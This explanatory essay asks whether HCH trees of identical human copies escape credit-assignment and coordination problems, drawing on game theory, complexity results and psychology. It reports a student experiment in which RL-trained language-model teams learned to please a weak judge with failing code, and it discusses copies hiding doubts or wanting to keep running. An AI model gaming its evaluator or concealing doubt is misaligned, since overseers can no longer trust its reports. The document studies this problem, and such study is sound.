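So far each person's contribution has been easy to separate from everyone else's. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben produce a result worth 1, and either of them could have produced it alone. Without Ann, Ben would still have produced it, so by this measure she contributed nothing. The same is true of Ben, so their credits add up to 0 although the result is worth 1.

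If the task needs both Ann and Ben, removing either one reduces the value of the result from 1 to 0, so each gets a credit of 1. The credits now add up to 2, again without anyone lying or boasting.

The Shapley value, from game theory, makes the credits add up to the team's total result. A member's Shapley value is the average amount by which the result improves when they join, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. If either Ann or Ben is enough to do the task, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. If the task needs both, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each person joins first in half of the orders, so each gets ½ in both cases.

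That is a reasonable way to divide a prize, but people who share a goal don't care much about the prize. They want to know what to do next. If either person is enough, the team can move Ben to other work without losing anything, but if the task needs both, moving him ruins the result. The Shapley value is the same in both cases, so the team can't use it to decide whether to move him. The earlier measure works for deciding whether to move Ben alone, but a team that saw two zeros and moved both people would lose everything. To make good decisions in general, the team needs to know what different combinations of members could achieve.

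A team of 20 people has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, including the empty one. Testing one a day would take about 2,870 years, though a tree could test them all at once. Even an ordinary team could test a sample by adding members one at a time in random orders. If a complete result is worth 1 and extra people never make it worse, 1,000 such orders would estimate each member's Shapley value with a typical error of at most 0.016. This takes about 20,000 tests instead of a million. The number of combinations is therefore a less serious obstacle than it first appears, provided someone can tell how good each result is.

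Wentworth had earlier written about cases where nobody can tell who was responsible, even in hindsight. In his example, a storm mixes up a pirate crew's gold. Each pirate knows how much he had, but they don't trust each other to report it honestly. The captain has them write down their amounts in secret, and if the total doesn't match the gold in the chest, he throws the chest overboard. As in Holmström's penalty scheme, the threat of waste removes the temptation to cheat.

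Wentworth also applied this trick to 100 workers who each make one part of a product, where one bad part ruins the product. If nobody can tell which part failed, the firm can punish everyone. He noted that this becomes expensive if many failures are accidents, because careful workers will be punished and will want higher pay to compensate.

If every copy of H did their best, the only remaining failures would be accidents. Suppose a product has 100 parts, each made by a different copy, and each copy makes a good part 99% of the time. All 100 parts are good only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. When the product fails, the probability that any particular copy made a bad part rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The copies would all gladly admit to a mistake, but none of them knows whether they made one, and they can learn very little about that from the product's failure. This is the clearest case for Wentworth's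 view, since shared values remove the temptation to hide mistakes but don't help the copies find out who made them. The copies would have to test each part separately, which is easy if the part is a sum but hard if it is a decision that some consideration wasn't worth investigating.

### Finding out what a contribution was worth

*The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that it is hard to learn from feedback without a model of how the parts affect the whole. A company that loses money, for example, needs some understanding of its sales, costs and products before it can tell which to change.

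The essay describes an early failure in AI. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began work on systems made of many small rules that paid each other in a virtual currency. A rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. But parasitic rules could become rich by activating useful rules without contributing anything. The accounting method gave these rules credit they didn't deserve, even though they had no desires and weren't trying to deceive anyone.

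AI researchers later found much better methods. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how a small change in each part of a network would affect its overall score. So credit assignment isn't always hard when the parts share an objective. But backpropagation needs a numerical score and a precise description of how every part affects it. An HCH tree may have no score, and because its nodes exchange ordinary sentences, it has no precise description of how each node affects the result.

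Working out the value of a contribution can also cost more than the contribution is worth. *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards*, from the research organisation Ought, describes someone with $100 to spend on improving a Wikipedia page. After a month there are about 500 edits. Some change a single character, some are major revisions and some undo earlier edits. The budget allows an average of only 20 cents per edit. If it costs $2 to assess an edit properly, assessing all of them would cost $1,000.

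Ought's first suggestion is to assess each edit with a small probability ε. If an assessed edit is worth r, its author gets r/ε, while the authors of the other edits get nothing. The expected payment is

ε × (r/ε) = r

so everyone has the right incentive on average. With ε = 1%, the assessments cost about $10, and an edit worth 20 cents has a 1 in 100 chance of earning $20. Ought admits that such payments would vary enormously and that real people dislike this.

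Copies with a common aim could do without the payments, but they would have to know which edits were good. This scheme leaves about 495 of the 500 edits unassessed. A method can therefore almost completely solve the incentive problem and still reveal very little about individual contributions.

Ought proposes training a model on the edits that someone has assessed, then using it to estimate the value of the rest. It expects that in the near future the model would rely mostly on the author's identity and similar background information, because people who made good edits before will probably do so again. In HCH every contribution has the same author, so the author's identity can't help and the copies would have to judge the content of the work.

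HCH would have enough labour to assess all 500 edits, but many make sense only in context. Someone who deletes a paragraph may be a vandal or preparing a larger revision. A node assessing one deletion would need to know what happened next, and another node would have to decide how much of that history to include in the question.

### A theorem about teams with one goal

Computer scientists have proved that planning for a team can be extremely hard even when its members want exactly the same thing. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents who take a series of actions and share one reward. Each agent sees only part of what is happening. The question is whether any set of plans, one for each agent, would earn at least a given reward on average. They compare this with the same problem for a single agent:

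| Who acts | Complexity of finding a plan | Time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent who sees everything | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent who sees only part | PSPACE-complete | Exponential for known exact methods |
| Two or more agents who see different parts | NEXP-complete | Very probably doubly exponential |

Polynomial time grows like n² or n³, where n is the size of the problem. Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ, and doubly exponential time like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. NEXP, or "nondeterministic exponential time", is the class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time to write down and check. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody can solve all of them in polynomial time.

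The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor, say 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with rules about which kinds of tile may lie next to each other. Two agents sit in separate rooms. Each sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. They must name the same tile if they have the same square, and tiles that obey the rules if their squares are neighbours. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be certain of success only if they have already agreed on a correct pattern for the whole floor. The game takes about 40 steps, but the pattern covers more than a million squares.

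Identical copies of H would presumably name the same tile if they saw the same square, which is an advantage here, but they would still have to find a correct pattern. With only two kinds of tile, there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ patterns. A tree with two subquestions per node would need 1,048,576 levels to try them all, which would take about 120 years at an hour per level. A cleverer search would be faster, but this shows that having unlimited copies of H does not make every search quick.

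The theorem is a better response to Dai's request for a mathematical model than any anecdote about companies, since it proves that shared goals are not enough to make coordination easy. But we can infer little from it about how HCH would perform on the questions people want to ask. It concerns the hardest cases and plans guaranteed to reach a given reward, whereas a real team can often manage with a plan that is merely good. It also measures how hard a plan is to find in advance, which is different from how hard it is to follow.

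The tile puzzle is also hard only because the agents can't talk. If they could tell each other which squares they had, they would only need two tiles that fit those squares and could ignore the rest of the floor. Copies in strong HCH could do this because they can exchange messages. In weak HCH, two copies on the same level can't talk to each other, but the copy above them can compare their answers and ask again.

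### Could HCH rerun the tree to find out?

In his last reply in the exchange, Dai wrote that it isn't necessarily a big problem for HCH if this kind of work is "detailed and costly", because in theory the tree has unlimited free labour. He thought the inefficiencies caused by different values might be different in kind, although he was not very confident about this.

HCH can also assign credit in a way that a firm can't, by answering the same question again from the same starting point with one contribution removed. The furniture firm that bought a scheduling program can't repeat the same season without it. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an approach similar to HCH's in machine learning, where researchers can try different versions of a whole system and compare their total scores.

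In the car example, the top node recommended the repair because £2,400 was less than £3,000. We can find which figure made the difference with four reruns, each counting one of the four figures behind those totals as zero. The recommendation changes only when we zero the £2,500 that a replacement would lose in value.

Rerunning the tree without one answer has some difficulties even here. If the gearbox price were missing, a sensible copy of H would notice and ask for it again, and another copy would supply the same figure. If the rerun allows this, every node is replaceable and none deserves any credit. The rerun has to prevent the replacement, or substitute a different answer and see what changes. Removing one figure at a time would also fail to show that either of two copies was enough on its own, as with Ann and Ben.

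If the copies' answers vary from one run to the next, comparing a single run that includes a contribution with a single run that omits it may be misleading. If the tree is right 55% of the time with the contribution and 50% without it, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 1,600 runs of each version. HCH can supply enough copies for these runs, but someone has to decide whether each answer is right.

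For some questions this is easy. A computer can check a formal proof or test a program, and the furniture firm can count its late deliveries. In these cases, rerunning the tree could settle most disputes about credit, and Dai's reply seems right.

For the car, a rerun shows that the £2,500 figure changed the recommendation from "replace it" to "repair it", but not whether the new recommendation was better. If H can't manage for two months without a car, the figure made the answer worse, even though it was accurate. To judge whether the figure helped, someone has to decide whether H should repair or replace the car, which is the question H originally asked.

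H could judge the two answers alone. Choosing between two answers is often easier than producing a good one, especially if both come with reasons. But H asked for help because the question was too hard or took too long, and both answers might leave out the delay. H could also give the comparison to a second tree, with as much labour as it needed. The second tree might investigate how long the repair takes and discover the problem. But it consists of copies of the same person, so if nobody in the first tree thought to ask about the delay, it's possible that nobody in the second will either.

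## Would well-meaning copies still distort credit?

The copies in the last examples told the truth and still struggled to work out whose contribution had helped. Real colleagues often don't tell the truth about this. As Dai pointed out, they all have a reason to claim too much credit. We can call this credit bending, whether people do it on purpose or by reflex. Dai said only that selfish credit bending must be a big part of why credit is hard to assign, but another commenter took this to mean that it is the main reason, and called that false.

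Wentworth's argument that good intentions would not prevent distorted credit relies partly on *Unconscious Economics*, an essay that describes three ways incentives affect behaviour. On a website that pays video makers by the view, one person writes misleading titles because she wants the money (conscious motivation). Another makes videos he likes but repeats whatever worked last time, so his titles slowly become more sensational without any plan (unconscious reinforcement). A third has always written sensational titles, and now gains more viewers and influence than her rivals without changing (selection). The essay suggests that selection probably matters more than conscious motivation. Dai read the essay and didn't find it obvious how it applied to HCH.

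### What could a copy gain?

The manager at the furniture firm credited his scheduling program because his bonus depended on it. A node has no bonus or career, and it stops after an hour. In weak HCH it doesn't even learn what the copy above did with its answer.

But H may still have selfish wishes, and his copies will share them along with his concern about malaria. If he wants his own page to be the one that settles the question, each copy will want this for a different page.

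Even a little vanity could matter in a large tree, because one node rarely decides the result. Suppose H values a right answer at 100 and the thought of his own page being useful at 1. If he exaggerates his findings, the copy above will use his page, but the chance of a right answer falls by half a percentage point. He expects to lose 0.5 and gain 1, so he exaggerates. If 100 copies do this and the harm adds up, the chance of a right answer falls by 50 percentage points, and each copy expects to lose 50 and gain 1.

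Holmström's selfish workers had a similar problem and no reason to trust each other's promises. Copies of H are in a better position because each can expect the others to decide as he does. They are the same person with the same instructions, so each can treat his decision as a decision for all 100. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. H could avoid the question by resolving, before the process starts, never to exaggerate.

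People sometimes cheat for very little. *Unconscious Economics* mentions mothers at a $10,000-a-year daycare who tell their children to pretend to be six instead of seven to save $3 at the cinema. A copy in HCH can't earn even that much, so Dai seems right that HCH would remove most deliberate distortion of credit, provided that each copy works once and then stops.

In some versions of HCH a node can call the same copy repeatedly, and Wentworth expected incentives in those versions to work much as they do in ordinary life. A copy who hopes to be called again, because he enjoys being useful or would prefer not to stop, has a reputation to protect, which gives him a reason to make his last answer look better than it was.

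### Habits that H already has

Wentworth agreed that people in some organisations, including start-ups he had worked at, mostly don't try to game credit. But he thought people still distort it reflexively to some extent, and that copies would too. He expected copies to hide evidence and arguments against their own answers and, if the tree could run experiments, to avoid or bury tests that might prove them wrong. If someone tried to trace the mistake behind a failed answer, he expected them to blame a subquestion elsewhere in the tree.

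Suppose the copy estimating further repairs to H's old car reaches £1,500 after fifty minutes. He then finds a page where several owners of the same model complain about rust. He decides they were unlucky and leaves rust out of his estimate. He wants H to get the right answer, but he has nearly finished, and it's easy to believe the rust doesn't matter. If the car later rusts through and a strong HCH tree investigates, he may point out that the question asked only about repairs "such a car tends to need", which would shift the fault to the copy who worded it.

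A node has little time to pick up such habits inside the tree, but H may have brought them with him after decades of ordinary life. If his teachers and employers preferred confident answers to tentative ones, he may have learned to leave out his doubts, in which case every copy will start with that habit.

Psychologists have studied a related habit called overclaiming, in which members of a group claim shares of the work that add up to more than 100%. In 1979, Ross and Sicoly asked married couples about household activities such as shopping and child care. Each couple's claims added up to 103% on average (Schroeder 2017, *Who's Really Doing the Work?*). Spouses also overestimated their own share of starting arguments and messing up the house, which suggests they weren't only trying to look good. Schroeder explains that people notice and remember their own actions more easily than other people's.

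This explanation implies that overclaiming should increase with group size, because larger groups have more people to overlook. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley tested this in four studies in *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016). In the study most useful for HCH, they randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago science museum to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a handgrip as many times as they could in a minute, and a counter recorded the squeezes. Afterwards, members of half the teams estimated only their own share of the team's total, while the rest estimated their teammates' shares before their own.

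The claims added up to 104% in the teams of three and nearly 114% in the teams of six. In the teams of six that estimated only their own shares, the total was 122.8%. The average member of those teams claimed 20.5% of the squeezes, but the true average must be 16.7%. Few people take much pride in squeezing a handgrip, so this is reasonable evidence that people overclaim even when they have very little to gain.

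The other studies found larger totals that are harder to interpret. The total was 205% for psychology articles with three authors and 261% for those with six. These figures are based on claims by first authors, who have usually done the most work, so part of the excess may reflect work they really did. Among 1,962 people who recalled groups from their own lives, the totals were 141% for small groups and 171% for large ones. These people chose which groups to recall and may have remembered the ones where they did a lot.

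None of these studies found anyone hiding evidence or avoiding a test. They support Wentworth's general point, that people distort credit without meaning to, better than they support his particular examples. The most likely equivalent in HCH is a copy who has spent an hour on rust and doesn't know what the other copies found. He will probably overestimate how much rust matters to the decision.

MBA students in study groups of eight or more claimed over 140% of the credit between them, but the researchers also found that they could easily reduce overclaiming by having students list the other members' names first. Chicago Booth's *Why teams overinflate their contributions* quotes their explanation that thinking about others helps people turn a sense of how hard they worked into an estimate of their share.

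HCH could do something similar. The node that splits a question knows all the subquestions, so it can list them for every copy below, or it can compare the answers itself without asking the copies how important their work was. Some error would probably remain. If the two halves of the handgrip experiment were equally large, the teams of six that thought about their teammates first still claimed about 105% in total.

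### Training that rewards single nodes

HCH itself contains no rewards, and the simplest form of iterated amplification trains a model to imitate the answers of a whole group. But a developer could restore an incentive that copying H had removed by instead using reinforcement learning, which trains a model to do more of whatever earns a high score. Suppose each node scores the answers it receives, and training rewards the copies below according to those scores. An answer that leaves out the rust will often score better than one full of doubts, unless the node above notices the omission. Training will then make such omissions more common, even if the model started with no tendency to seek credit.

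Park, in *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project at Stanford, tested several ways of rewarding members of a team. Three language models discussed programming problems and wrote code together. A smaller model read the conversation and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1, but it couldn't see the tests that showed whether the code worked. Park trained teams under three rules:

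- With a joint reward, every member received the team's score.
- With individual grades, the smaller model also graded each member's contribution, and each member received that grade.
- With counterfactual credit, Park's program replaced one member's contribution with a new attempt, had the result scored again, and rewarded the member for the difference.

After training, Park tried the teams on 50 new problems. The table gives averages over five training runs for each rule.

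| Reward | Share of programs that worked | Score from the smaller model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model working alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Joint reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Individual grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Individual grades did badly, as the argument about single nodes predicts. But the joint reward did just as badly, although no member could gain from it at another's expense. The smaller model gave programs that failed an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.73 for programs that worked, and it praised teams for their discussion and peer review even when their code failed every test. A team whose members share one reward can still learn to please the judge. Developers who wanted honest nodes would therefore have to consider both who gets the credit and how well the node above can judge an answer.

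Counterfactual credit resembles rerunning an HCH tree with one contribution changed. It is not obvious why this method worked so well. Park suggests that it ties each member's reward to their real effect, but it measures their effect on the smaller model's score, which a member could raise with impressive nonsense. The experiment also used only one pair of models and one kind of task. The three members shared most of their parameters but trained separately, so they were not exact copies.

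### Messages that spread

Selection can change an organisation even if nobody's behaviour changes. In one example from *Unconscious Economics*, a company pays its salespeople by commission and ignores customer complaints. The more manipulative salespeople sell more, so they gain influence and eventually help set company policy. They may then choose manipulative policies in good faith, because they are the kind of people who find such policies sensible.

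Because HCH has no promotions and all its staff are the same person, Wentworth thought that selection would mostly act on messages. In this process, called memetic selection, messages spread because people pass them on, whether or not the messages are true.

In his example, a copy far down the tree ignores the question he received and argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The copy above finds the argument gripping and passes it on, as does the next, until it reaches the top. A very large tree would produce an enormous number of such messages. The copies would have to choose which ones to forward, so the person at the top might receive only the most gripping. All of the copies could mean well, because someone who receives an urgent warning may feel that it would be irresponsible to ignore it.

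Wentworth gave no numbers, but a toy model with invented ones shows when this would be a problem. Suppose each node asks b subquestions and the tree has d levels below the top, so there are bᵈ copies at the bottom. A fraction f of these send an urgent but irrelevant message. Every copy who receives such a message includes it in his own answer with probability p. To get into the final answer, a message has to pass d copies in a row, the last of them at the top. The expected number that succeed is

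f × bᵈ × pᵈ = f(bp)ᵈ

With ten subquestions per node and one such message for every 10,000 copies at the bottom, the expected numbers are:

| Chance that a copy forwards the message | 6 levels | 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0000016 | 0.0000000001 |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 20% | 0.0064 | 105 |

Each extra level makes the tree ten times larger but also gives one more copy the chance to stop each message. The problem therefore gets worse with depth if copies forward more than one message in ten, and becomes rarer if they forward fewer. If they forward 20%, the problem grows with depth, but a tree with six levels would almost never have it, so a successful trial with a small tree would be poor evidence that a deep one is safe.

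In the tree with 20 levels, the copies at the bottom send 10¹⁶ irrelevant messages, and about one in 95 trillion gets into the final answer. If some messages are more gripping than others, the ones that get through will not be typical. Suppose one irrelevant message in 1,000 is gripping, and copies forward gripping messages 40% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. After five levels, the two kinds are about equally common. After ten, gripping messages outnumber the rest by about 1,050 to 1.

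But the same process can favour the truth. If H forwards 50% of true warnings and 40% of false ones, each level multiplies the ratio of true to false warnings by 1.25, so after 20 levels the ratio is about 87 times what it was at the bottom. A deep tree amplifies H's good judgement as well as his weaknesses. Wentworth's worry is most convincing for messages that are gripping for reasons unrelated to their truth. With 10¹⁶ attempts, it's quite possible that some false message would be more persuasive than any true one.

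Wentworth also thought that selection would make the reflexive distortion of credit worse. If nine copies report their doubts about an answer and a tenth leaves them out, the tenth will sound the most certain, and the node above may prefer his version. Even if H rarely hides his doubts, answers without them could then become more common towards the top of the tree.

### The same person at every level

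The toy model assumes that each copy decides independently. Copies of H are unlikely to do this, because an argument that convinces one of them will often convince the next. In the extreme case, one message in five always convinces H and the others never do. H still forwards 20% of the messages at the bottom on average, but in the tree with six levels, where 100 copies send an irrelevant message, 20 of those messages reach the final answer instead of 0.0064. Even if only one message in 20 always convinces H, five still get through.

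H's remedies also apply at every level. If he decides never to forward a message that doesn't answer the question, every copy will follow the rule, so no such message will get past the first copy above the bottom. An employer with thousands of different staff would have to persuade each of them to follow it, and some would forget.

That rule would also stop the copy who priced the gearbox from mentioning the two-month delay. A less strict rule would let a copy forward something unexpected if he could explain how it might change the answer to the question above. H could easily explain this for the delay. He would find it harder for most urgent but irrelevant messages, though a persuasive message might come with a persuasive explanation.

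Shah accepted that the mechanisms in *Unconscious Economics* could be a major problem for schemes that split up problems. But he didn't think there was strong real-world evidence that they alone make a team not worth having. The toy model can't supply that evidence, because nobody has measured how often a person would forward such messages.

### Experiments and the choice of H

One commenter thought HCH is especially vulnerable to memetic selection because its copies can rarely check anything against the world. He asked Wentworth about a version in which H works in a laboratory and can run experiments on many of the subquestions. Suppose that copies in the toy model would forward 20% of irrelevant messages, but that an experiment at each level exposes 60% of those. The chance of forwarding falls to 8%, and the expected number of arrivals after 20 levels falls from 105 to about one millionth.

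These tests would have to work separately at each level. Repeating an experiment won't reveal a mistake that the experiment can't detect. Claims that nobody can test would also survive more often than others, so they might make up most of what the top node receives.

Wentworth warned that copies would avoid tests that might prove them wrong. HCH can address this well because the node above can give each test to a fresh copy who has not written an answer. The fresh copy may share the first copy's blind spots, but he has no reason to protect the first copy's work.

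Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the copies could run experiments, but he didn't think lacking them would be fatal. He pointed out that background knowledge already contains far more evidence than any experiment ever run. Without experiments, he expected copies of himself to spend much of their effort on staying in touch with reality.

Another suggestion was to choose H more carefully. H could be a team, such as Wentworth, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Dai working together at every node. Designers could also use different people at different levels. Suppose four people take turns, and each is always convinced by an independent random fifth of the messages. Then 0.16% of messages would convince all four, so the 20 arrivals in the tree with six levels would fall to 0.16. But in the tree with 20 levels, 0.16% of 10¹⁶ messages is still 16 trillion. Using different people would also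 sacrifice some of the shared values that were supposed to make HCH better than a firm.

Good character may not be enough in H either. A reviewer of *Unconscious Economics* argued that people can avoid an incentive only if they understand what it rewards: "One cannot have model-free integrity." By this standard, H should know how messages spread and which of his own habits help them spread.

Wentworth thought he might meet that standard. He was picturing a society of copies of himself, with more freedom than the nodes of a strict tree, and he did not think memetic selection in particular would cripple it, because his copies would watch for it. He was more pessimistic about the vast majority of other people. But he wasn't confident about himself, because he thought most people are too optimistic about copies of themselves.

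Research on bias gives him a reason to be careful. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people see biases much more readily in others than in themselves. In their surveys, people rated themselves less biased than the average American, their classmates and other travellers at an airport. So designers would learn little by asking candidates for the role of H whether they would hide contrary evidence.

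The designers could instead test the candidates. If they hid 29 irrelevant but urgent messages among ordinary work and a candidate forwarded none of them, they could be about 95% confident that he forwards fewer than one in ten messages of that kind. But they would have to write or collect the 29 messages themselves, and they would have no practical way to produce one as persuasive as the messages that survive 20 levels of selection.

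## What do small organisations with shared aims show?

Dai had doubted that human institutions could show whether credit is hard to assign when no one is self-interested. Wentworth replied that in most of the start-ups where he had worked, each with about 20 people, his colleagues seemed to want the same thing and didn't try to game the credit. He thought the alignment research community was much the same in 2022, although he would be surprised if that lasted another three years. He thought many other small and medium-sized organisations, especially non-profits, were probably like this too. But his start-ups still had "no shortage" of coordination problems.

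If Wentworth was right that 20 colleagues who weren't competing for credit still got in each other's way, competition for credit can't be the only reason that groups do. He also wanted to conclude that copies of H would have the same problems, but that follows only if the remaining causes are present in HCH. It's hard to tell whether they are, because he didn't describe the problems at his start-ups. Two engineers might have built the same feature because neither knew about the other's work, which is waste that HCH could tolerate. Or a customer's request might have changed its meaning on the way from sales to engineering, and a tree of copies might garble requests in the same way.

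People who are honest about credit may still want different things. Suppose a founder owns 40% of a start-up and an engineer owns 0.5%, and a weekend of extra work would make the company worth £100,000 more. The founder would gain £40,000 and the engineer £500. Both may describe their work honestly and still disagree about whether to work that weekend. Wentworth's start-ups could therefore have had very little dishonesty about credit and quite a lot of conflict.

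### Prices among friends

Another participant in the discussion supported Wentworth with two examples from daily life. Early in the pandemic, the members of a group house often spent hours each week negotiating what they were allowed to do. For instance, they could order takeaway food if they put it in the oven for 20 minutes, and walk with friends outdoors if they stayed six feet apart. The negotiation tired everyone out. Later the house let people do as they liked, but they had to work out the risk they had run and pay the house $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of infection.

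To set the price, the housemates estimated what an infection would cost each of them, divided by a million, and added up the results. If ten people each put the cost at $100,000, the price is

10 × $100,000 / 1,000,000 = $1

If a walk carries 5 microcovids and a party carries 600, someone who would pay $20 for the walk and $100 for the party goes for the walk and skips the party, without asking permission. With the charge in place, the house spent much less time negotiating, and nobody needed to be told off, because anyone who made a mistake paid for it.

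The housemates trusted each other to be completely honest about their risks, so lying didn't cause the hours of negotiation. But their interests could still differ, because the person who went to a party had all the fun while the other nine bore most of the risk. The charge gave that person a reason to count the others' risk, which copies who cared equally about everyone would do anyway. Such copies would still find the $1 figure useful, because few people can guess how much riskier a party is than a walk. To find out how much of the improvement came from the figure and how much from the payment, the house would have had to publish the figure without collecting money.

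The solution also required only one good idea and some arithmetic. H could do the arithmetic once and give the result to every copy. So the example is better evidence that honest people can be slow to find a good procedure than that they can't coordinate once they have one.

The other example comes from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. When someone there wants a colleague to stay late for a meeting, move a desk or change a deadline, they sometimes negotiate a payment, and the request goes ahead only if both accept the price. It is hard to know how much a request is worth to one person and how much trouble it causes the other. Sometimes a request seemed clearly right, but the colleague named a much higher price than expected, and it turned out the person asking had overlooked a drawback. The participant didn't think different goals were the main reason for these negotiations.

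Copies of H would already know about some of these burdens. If H hates working late, every copy knows that about every other copy. But a copy wouldn't know that another one is halfway through a proof and would lose track of the argument if he stopped. So the copies wouldn't need to ask about each other's tastes, but they would still need to ask what the others were doing.

### Ten engineers, or a hundred

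A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams described a problem that would be harder for HCH to avoid. He granted that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any of them could alone, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understand much the same things about the project. At his last job he often sketched the algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and chips, and worked out what the users needed, even though he wasn't the best person at any of these tasks. He did this because the best solution to a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem may disappear once someone realises that the users' real requirements are slightly different.

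He concluded that a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time can't replace the ten, because nobody would understand the project well enough to do their part. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person needs 8 hours to understand the project. Ten people working 100 hours each would have 920 of their 1,000 hours left for the design. A hundred people working 10 hours each would have only 200 of their 1,000 hours left. If a thousand people worked an hour each, none of them would finish learning.

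This account doesn't depend on selfishness, and adding people doesn't obviously help, since another person with an hour to spend is no better prepared than the last one. The account is the closest thing in the discussion to what Dai asked for. HCH could avoid the problem if H found a way to divide the project so that each copy needed to understand only a small part. In the engineer's experience, people who tried this often regretted where they had divided the project.

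### Testimony in favour of teams

Others drew the opposite lesson from working life. Shah felt "pretty good" about the claim that small teams in the real world beat individuals. Another commenter said it was obvious that groups achieve things no individual can, often because different parts of a company work on different parts of a problem. As evidence, he cited the start-ups funded by Y Combinator, an investor in young technology companies. He said that their value when sold or taken public rises roughly in line with their number of employees, and that basically all of those worth more than $100 million have over 100 staff. He also had the impression that very few companies earn even $1 million in revenue per employee, but had no data set for this.

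Wentworth replied that a hundred people obviously get more done in a month than one person, because they work a hundred times as many hours. For HCH, the important question is whether a group can succeed when no member does a large part of the work. He also doubted that a company's staff create its value. He thought companies tend to become valuable first and then hire people, and pointed out that Google makes very little of its money from the large majority of employees who don't work on search. Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion, or about $77 million per employee.

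This is a fair reply to the statistics about Y Combinator, since a correlation between value and staff doesn't show which came first. But it doesn't explain why companies keep hiring. If extra staff were useless, a company with plenty of money would do better not to spend it on them. A later commenter suggested that a team's speed grows with about the square root of its size, so that 100 people create ten times as much value as one. He based this on a handful of mostly programming projects, including one that grew from one person to about 60 and then shrank to five.

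By this rule, each member of a team of 100 is only a tenth as productive as someone working alone. That is expensive for a firm that has to pay them, but it would be fine for HCH, where labour is free and 10,000 copies would still be ten times as fast as 100. The output of the engineer's teams, by contrast, would fall to nothing if a manager divided the same hours among too many people. The two accounts are compatible because the square root rule describes teams whose members stay on a project long enough to learn it, and HCH's nodes don't stay that long.

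### Pulling ropes and shouting

Start-ups differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell how much of their trouble comes from poor motivation and how much from poor coordination. Psychologists have separated the two in the laboratory for very simple tasks. In an early experiment, Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope. They averaged 63 kg alone, but groups of eight managed only 248 kg, less than half the 504 kg expected from eight individual pulls. According to FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a teaching text, Ringelmann first attributed the shortfall to poor coordination, because people weren't pulling at the same time or equally hard.

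Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, repeated the experiment with 102 students in groups of six, then changed it to remove coordination. They blindfolded another 36 students and told each one that up to five others were pulling behind him. The others were assistants who only pretended to pull, grunting and swaying the rope an inch or two, and none of the students suspected anything. Each student was pulling alone, so if he pulled less hard in a "group", he must have been making less effort.

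Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, ran a similar experiment with shouting. Their 36 students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, so they could not hear how many others were shouting with them. Sometimes a student shouted alone but believed that one or five others were shouting too.

The table gives the average output per person as a percentage of what people produced when they knew they were alone.

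| Task and group size | Supposed group (less effort only) | Real group (less effort and poor coordination) |
|---|---|---|
| Rope, 2 people | 90% | 91% |
| Rope, 3 people | 85% | 82% |
| Rope, 6 people | 86% | 78% |
| Shouting, 2 people | 82% | 66% |
| Shouting, 6 people | 74% | 36% |

In rope pulling, reduced effort explains all of the loss in pairs and about two-thirds of it in groups of six. This comparison is rough because the two experiments differed slightly. In shouting, Latane and colleagues attributed about half the loss to reduced effort and half to coordination. So Ringelmann was at most partly right, and experiments support Dai's view that motives matter a great deal, even in tasks that take a few seconds.

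The shouting experiment also supports Wentworth, because six students who all tried their hardest would still have lost much of their potential volume. But their coordination problem was mostly physical, since sound waves partly cancel each other, people face in different directions, and their loudest moments don't coincide. Nobody misunderstood what to do. We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate what share of a start-up's problems would remain without self-interest, and the shares differ considerably even between rope-pulling and shouting.

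The students also had no common aim beyond doing what a researcher had asked. Latane and colleagues suggested that they may have expected others to slack, thought that a moderate amount of noise was enough, or realised that nobody could tell who was shouting. Holmström's team members are tempted to slack for the last of these reasons. Latane and colleagues gave the Israeli kibbutz as an example of a group with a stronger common purpose. In 1959, kibbutzim produced 22% of the eggs with 16% of the chickens, which is almost 50% more eggs per chicken than other farms. On Soviet collective farms, by contrast, peasants could keep what they grew on private plots, which took up less than 1% of the agricultural land but produced 21% of the value of farm output.

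Dai could use this comparison, since kibbutz members had chosen a shared way of life and Soviet peasants mostly hadn't. But the two countries were very different, and better feed or equipment could also explain the gap in egg production.

Ingham and colleagues asked whether an established rowing crew would lose less performance than students who had just met, since the rowers had practised together and might feel more responsible for each other. They left the question to later research. The answer would be useful for HCH, because its copies could have a procedure ready before they start.

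### Groups that agree about the best outcome

Economists have studied a game that comes closer to Wentworth's start-ups, because all the players prefer the same outcome. Each player secretly chooses a whole number from 1 to 7. In the version that John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran with students in Texas, a player earned

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number)

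Each player earns $1.30, the most anyone can get, if everyone chooses 7, and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. But someone who chooses 7 while another player chooses 1 earns only $0.10. The number is like the care each person takes over one section of a joint report whose quality depends on its worst section.

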